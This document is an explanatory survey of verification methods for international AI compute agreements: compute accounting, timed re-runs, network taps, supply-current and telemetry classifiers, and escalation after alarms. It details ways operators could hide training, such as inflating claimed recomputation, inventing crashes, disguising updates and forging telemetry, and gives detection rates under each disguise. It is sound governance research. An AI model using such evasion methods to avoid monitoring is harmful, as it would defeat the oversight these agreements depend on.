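Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Timing, which they do not list as a separate layer, would fit best into the sensor layer, where inspectors re-run some of the declared work on trusted chips and check that the declared total is consistent with the sensor readings. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation.

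### Compute accounting

Checking for undeclared work at a known data centre is like auditing a company's accounts. Scher and Thiergart describe how the operator would keep a register of what its chips did, and the verifier would check it, for example by re-running part of the work. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation, which Scher and Thiergart warn is not trivial to show.

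Suppose a cluster of 5,000 H100s has been running for 88 days, and its operator declares a single training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the peak 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, the cluster could have performed 3.76 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that rate, it could have performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The extra 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have gone to a hidden training run, or the declared run may have been slow. The operator could account for all 88 days by claiming that the declared run averaged 27 per cent of the peak rate.

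More generally, let *N* be the number of chips, *T* the length of the period, *P* the peak rate of one chip and *C* the number of declared operations. If the declared work ran at a share *u* of the peak rate, it took up *C* / (*uP*) of the available chip time. Hidden work running at a share *v* of the peak rate could then amount to

*H* = *v* × (*NTP* − *C* / *u*)

operations. The verifier knows *N*, *T* and *P*, and the operator declares *C*, so the result depends on *u* and *v*.

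| Assumption | Room for hidden operations |
|---|---|
| Declared run reached 27% of peak | Almost none, apart from idle units |
| Declared and hidden runs both reached 40% | 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Declared run reached 40%, hidden run 100% | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Both reached 100% | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Both reached 100%, hidden run used 8-bit numbers | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The last row uses the cautious assumption that Kimpson and colleagues make when they calculate how much hidden work could fit on a machine. They use the published peak rates for both kinds of work because the operator controls the real rates. Their own test programs on an A100 reached only 79 per cent of the 16-bit peak and 49 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Using these measured rates would lower their worst-case figure for power measurements from 1.16 times the machine's capacity to 0.91.

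#### Testing the claimed utilisation

A timed re-run can narrow the range in the table because it tests the operator's value of *u*. Suppose the register lists 9 seconds for each training step. The verifier repeats a few steps on trusted chips of the same type, with the declared software, and they take 6 seconds. The operator must then explain a third of its chip time. If the steps also take 9 seconds on the trusted chips, the re-run is consistent with the register, although the operator might have faster code that it did not declare.

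If the reference time is accurate to within 3 per cent, the uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to about 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the remaining uncertainty is still enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on more than 10 trillion tokens.

Such accuracy will be hard to achieve for a large cluster. The 5,000 chips spend part of every step exchanging results, and a small trusted cluster cannot reproduce those delays exactly. The verifier has to allow for the delays, or an honest operator will look slow, but if it accepts the operator's estimate of them, the operator can exaggerate. Avoiding both problems requires estimating the best utilisation that a given job could achieve on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

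#### Operations that the chips perform twice

The verifier also has to decide which operations count. During training, a program runs the model forwards, then works backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some and calculate them again.

A training program that recalculates all its intermediate results instead of storing them performs about eight operations per weight per token instead of six. A training run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations without recalculation then takes 1.33 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the operator declares that it recalculates everything but stores the results, it could hide 0.33 × 10<sup>25</sup> other operations. Repeating the calculation would not expose this, because the recalculated numbers are the same as the stored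 ones. The verifier would have to time the faster version of the program, which stores the results, and check whether they could have fitted into the chips' memory.

Crashes cause a similar problem. A large run that fails has to restart from its last saved copy, so the cluster repeats hours of work. An operator could invent a crash to explain time it spent on something else. The verifier could ask for the results of the lost hours as evidence, but the operator could provide them only if it had saved them. Baker and colleagues identify duplicated operations as a specific difficulty for compute accounting and outline ways to handle them.

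#### Accounts for text generation

Counting operations works badly for a memory-bound job, which keeps the chip busy while its arithmetic units are almost idle. The count would show almost all of the chip's capacity as free, although measuring chip time would show that it was fully used.

The verifier needs to account separately for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and time. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests simulating how much of each resource the declared work would use and comparing the simulation with the number of tokens the hardware produced. The verifier could then at least see which hidden jobs would have fitted alongside the declared work, even if the run time matched the declaration exactly.

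### A design that makes timing optional

Cankaya's working draft, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, is a design for an agreement between rival states. It is meant for existing AI chips and does not rely on any digital component that both sides have to trust. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, collect the main evidence:

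1. The taps hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which sends the same light to both sides. The prover can therefore check that the taps send the verifier nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of the jobs it belongs to.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers in its own building.
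5. At least three computers from different suppliers repeat the work. One is trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
6. The computers release a result only if they agree.

Cankaya also allows for timed memory challenges, similar to the residency test, but treats them as an optional addition.

Cankaya considers it insufficient to check total training operations or the split between training and text generation, partly because of what an agreement might forbid. Cankaya's examples of possible rules include a list of approved models and a list of banned uses, such as secret influence campaigns. The hardest violation to detect would be using an approved model for a banned task. The run time and total number of operations would look normal, but the input and output text could reveal the purpose.

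Cost is another reason. A device that times memory has to be much closer to the chip than a network tap, which makes it more complex and more expensive to install. Distinguishing the memory of individual servers could also require one device per server. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

The third reason is that the method is unproven. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet used timing over a network to tell whether data is in one server's memory or another's. Judging by published delays, it should be possible from close by. A server reads its own main memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a fast cluster network takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, the network card adds irregular delays of only tens to a few hundred nanoseconds,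 so a device at the server's network port should be able to detect the difference, though a verifier abroad probably could not.

#### What the taps would miss

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, specifies such a tap in more detail. Besides hashing the traffic, the device would overwrite parts of each message's header where the prover could hide information, using random numbers that both sides generate together so that neither can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They present a design and have not tested a finished device against attackers.

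The device would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world, to stop the results of a hidden job from getting out. It would not directly detect the job itself. This is a strong defence against the theft or transfer of a secretly trained model. If the prover could smuggle out 1,000 bits per second by some other route, such as radio signals or the power line, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take almost 18 years to send. But a page of text would take less than a minute, so the defence is much weaker when a hidden model only has to send out short answers.

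The prover could also leave the hidden model in place and use it later. Cankaya's draft therefore adds memory wiping and resource accounting as defences. Run time matters to both, so it plays a larger part in the complete system than the word "optional" suggests.

### Current, telemetry and other signals

As well as affecting run time, undeclared work changes how much current a chip draws, how hot it gets and how much data it sends. Researchers have tested some of these signals more thoroughly than timing, although mostly on single chips.

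#### Supply current

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with a probe around its power cable. The verifier would own the probe, and the operator would control only the GPU's software. On the test day, training alternated with declared text generation in 188 scored episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, when the alarm occurred, and generated text for only about 28 minutes, with no false alarms. A test this short is compatible with a true rate of up to about six false alarms per hour of text generation. If the single alarm reflects the true rate during idle time, 10,000 idle chips would raise about 1,200 false alarms per hour.

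The test covered one model with 168 million weights, far smaller than any in commercial use. The hidden training that most resembled declared work scored only slightly above the alarm threshold. An operator that adjusted its hidden training to evade the monitor might score below that threshold.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the same type of GPU but a different method. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other programs, then trained a classifier to label each workload as training, text generation or non-AI work. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the model's weights, a step limited by memory bandwidth.

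The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways: splitting the update into smaller pieces, slowing the training down, mixing it with text generation, and mixing text generation with training that changes only a small set of added weights. They tested each disguise on a classifier built from examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under each of the first three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a check for the power dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent.

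The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training of the same model, so an operator that used them to escape detection would still train more slowly. Gargiulo and Kulp do not claim to have covered everything a hostile operator might try.

#### Built-in telemetry

NVIDIA's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and other figures. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these figures once per second without measurably slowing the GPU. They put the slowdown from a more detailed monitoring method at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, which would make any timing test meaningless.

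According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the telemetry classifier was 98 per cent accurate on average across 20 kinds of disguise, but detected only 43 per cent of the hardest. Kimpson adds that the study covered nine types of GPU, far more than either study of supply current.

However, the operator can forge or replay these readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that no improvement to the classifier would let it detect this. A fresh timed challenge at least rules out replay. Telemetry is still useful for monitoring an operator that is careless or only mildly dishonest.

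#### Comparing the evidence

| Signal | Who controls the sensor | What the tests covered | Result | Tested against a determined state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run time of challenges | The verifier, if it uses its own clock | Two GPUs with several language models | Clear delays, but no error rates | No |
| Supply current, compared with declared work | The verifier | One H200 with one small model | All 188 hidden episodes found | No, the operator did not adapt |
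| Supply current, classified by type of work | The verifier | One H200 with 17 models | 97% accuracy; 48–88% detection of the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule | No, only four disguises |
| Built-in telemetry | The operator's software | Nine GPU types and 20 kinds of disguise | 98% average accuracy; 43% detection of the hardest disguise | No, and forged readings would defeat it |
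| Network records | The verifier, while the operator checks what the device sends | A design | No detection results | No |

Another proposal is to detect training from the power draw of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates a site with one main workload and many smaller ones, and searches its power draw for the regular rhythm of training steps.

Electrical current is so far better tested than timing as a signal that a chip is training. Timing needs no probe, but its most precise tests must also be done on site, where inspectors have little reason to rely on timing alone.

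#### Combining time and power

Combining run time with power measurements could give stronger evidence than either alone, because the operator would need an explanation that fits both. If an operator hid extra work and blamed the longer run time on a slower clock or a power cap, a power meter could expose the false claim.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that re-running the declared work reduces the worst-case figure from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Otherwise the figure stays near 1. They say that no method for fixing or observing the clock is ready for use, and suggest using an antenna to pick up the chip's radio emissions.

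A timed challenge might supply part of the missing information. If the answer to a compute-bound challenge comes back on time, the declared chip must have run at about the expected clock speed or faster, provided it did the work itself. But the operator could change the clock speed as soon as the challenge ended. Kimpson and colleagues leave combinations of signals to later work.

Their worst case is also somewhat unrealistic, because it assumes that the hidden operations multiply zeros, which uses the least energy but computes nothing. They measured two versions of a language-model component, which used about five times as much energy per operation. If all hidden work used at least that much, the figure would fall from 0.34 to 0.07. They caution that other useful work might use less.

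### What happens after an alarm

An alarm would be more serious between rival states than between a company and its cloud provider. Cankaya warns in the system overview that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that cheating becomes safe if it accepts every excuse. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends with a finding of either error or intent.

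Kimpson compares an alarm from the current monitor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself mean that a state has broken the rules. The comparison suits timing even better, because a late answer can have many innocent causes. An inspector could first repeat the test at an unpredictable time, then move the same job to another chip, and finally ask to see the machine. This works only if the agreement gives inspectors the right to take the later steps. A verifier abroad with no access to the building would have only the late answer and the operator's explanation.

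### Existing chips, new chips and idle chips

Timing appeals to policymakers partly because the verifier can send a challenge to hardware that is already in use. The wait for better hardware could be long. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined would need years of research before anyone could use them. An operator can also answer a challenge made of random numbers without revealing its models or its customers' data. Compute accounting loses some of these advantages, because the verifier needs details of the declared jobs and somewhere to re-run them.

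Security features built into AI chips could eventually provide more precise evidence. Baker and colleagues think these could leave the smallest margin of error of all their layers, because the features could record what a chip actually did. But states would first have to solve difficult security problems, and might have to replace the chips they already have.

Scher and Thiergart see a secure processor placed next to an existing AI chip as a possible middle way. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

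Cankaya recommends that researchers give much less priority to the search for processors that both sides can trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, a change that is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that experts in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a strong argument against relying on a complex new security chip, but it also applies to the clock in a timing test. The inspector's device has to be simple enough for the operator to accept, or each side has to bring its own.

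#### Limiting what the chips can do

An agreement could also make forbidden work impractical, which would leave less to detect by timing. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which is fast enough for text but too slow for exchanging training results.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chat service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends. At that size, a link of 1 gigabit per second could carry about 600,000 tokens per second, but the same link would take almost 19 minutes to send one full set of 16-bit training updates for a model with 70 billion weights. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the limit, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

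It would be simplest to verify that a chip is switched off. An inspector who has disconnected and sealed a rack does not need a reference model, a threshold or an estimate of utilisation. Kimpson and colleagues found that even an idle A100 drew 63 to 96 watts, so a power meter could probably show if somebody had reconnected one. Joint control of a data centre, as in the earlier suggestion of one in Greenland, would similarly replace difficult measurements with people watching each other. Switching chips off also stops their lawful use, so states would probably accept it only for some of their chips, or in an emergency.

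Physical inspection needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Timing could then serve a smaller purpose, such as checking between visits that the counted chips still respond at the expected speed.

#### Official measures

Most of these proposals are for agreements that do not yet exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes its subject as preparation for potential international agreements, and notes that existing binding rules in some jurisdictions cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing. The temporary American rule on large training runs required reports. The Chip Security Act, under which reply times might be used, concerns where chips are, not what they compute.
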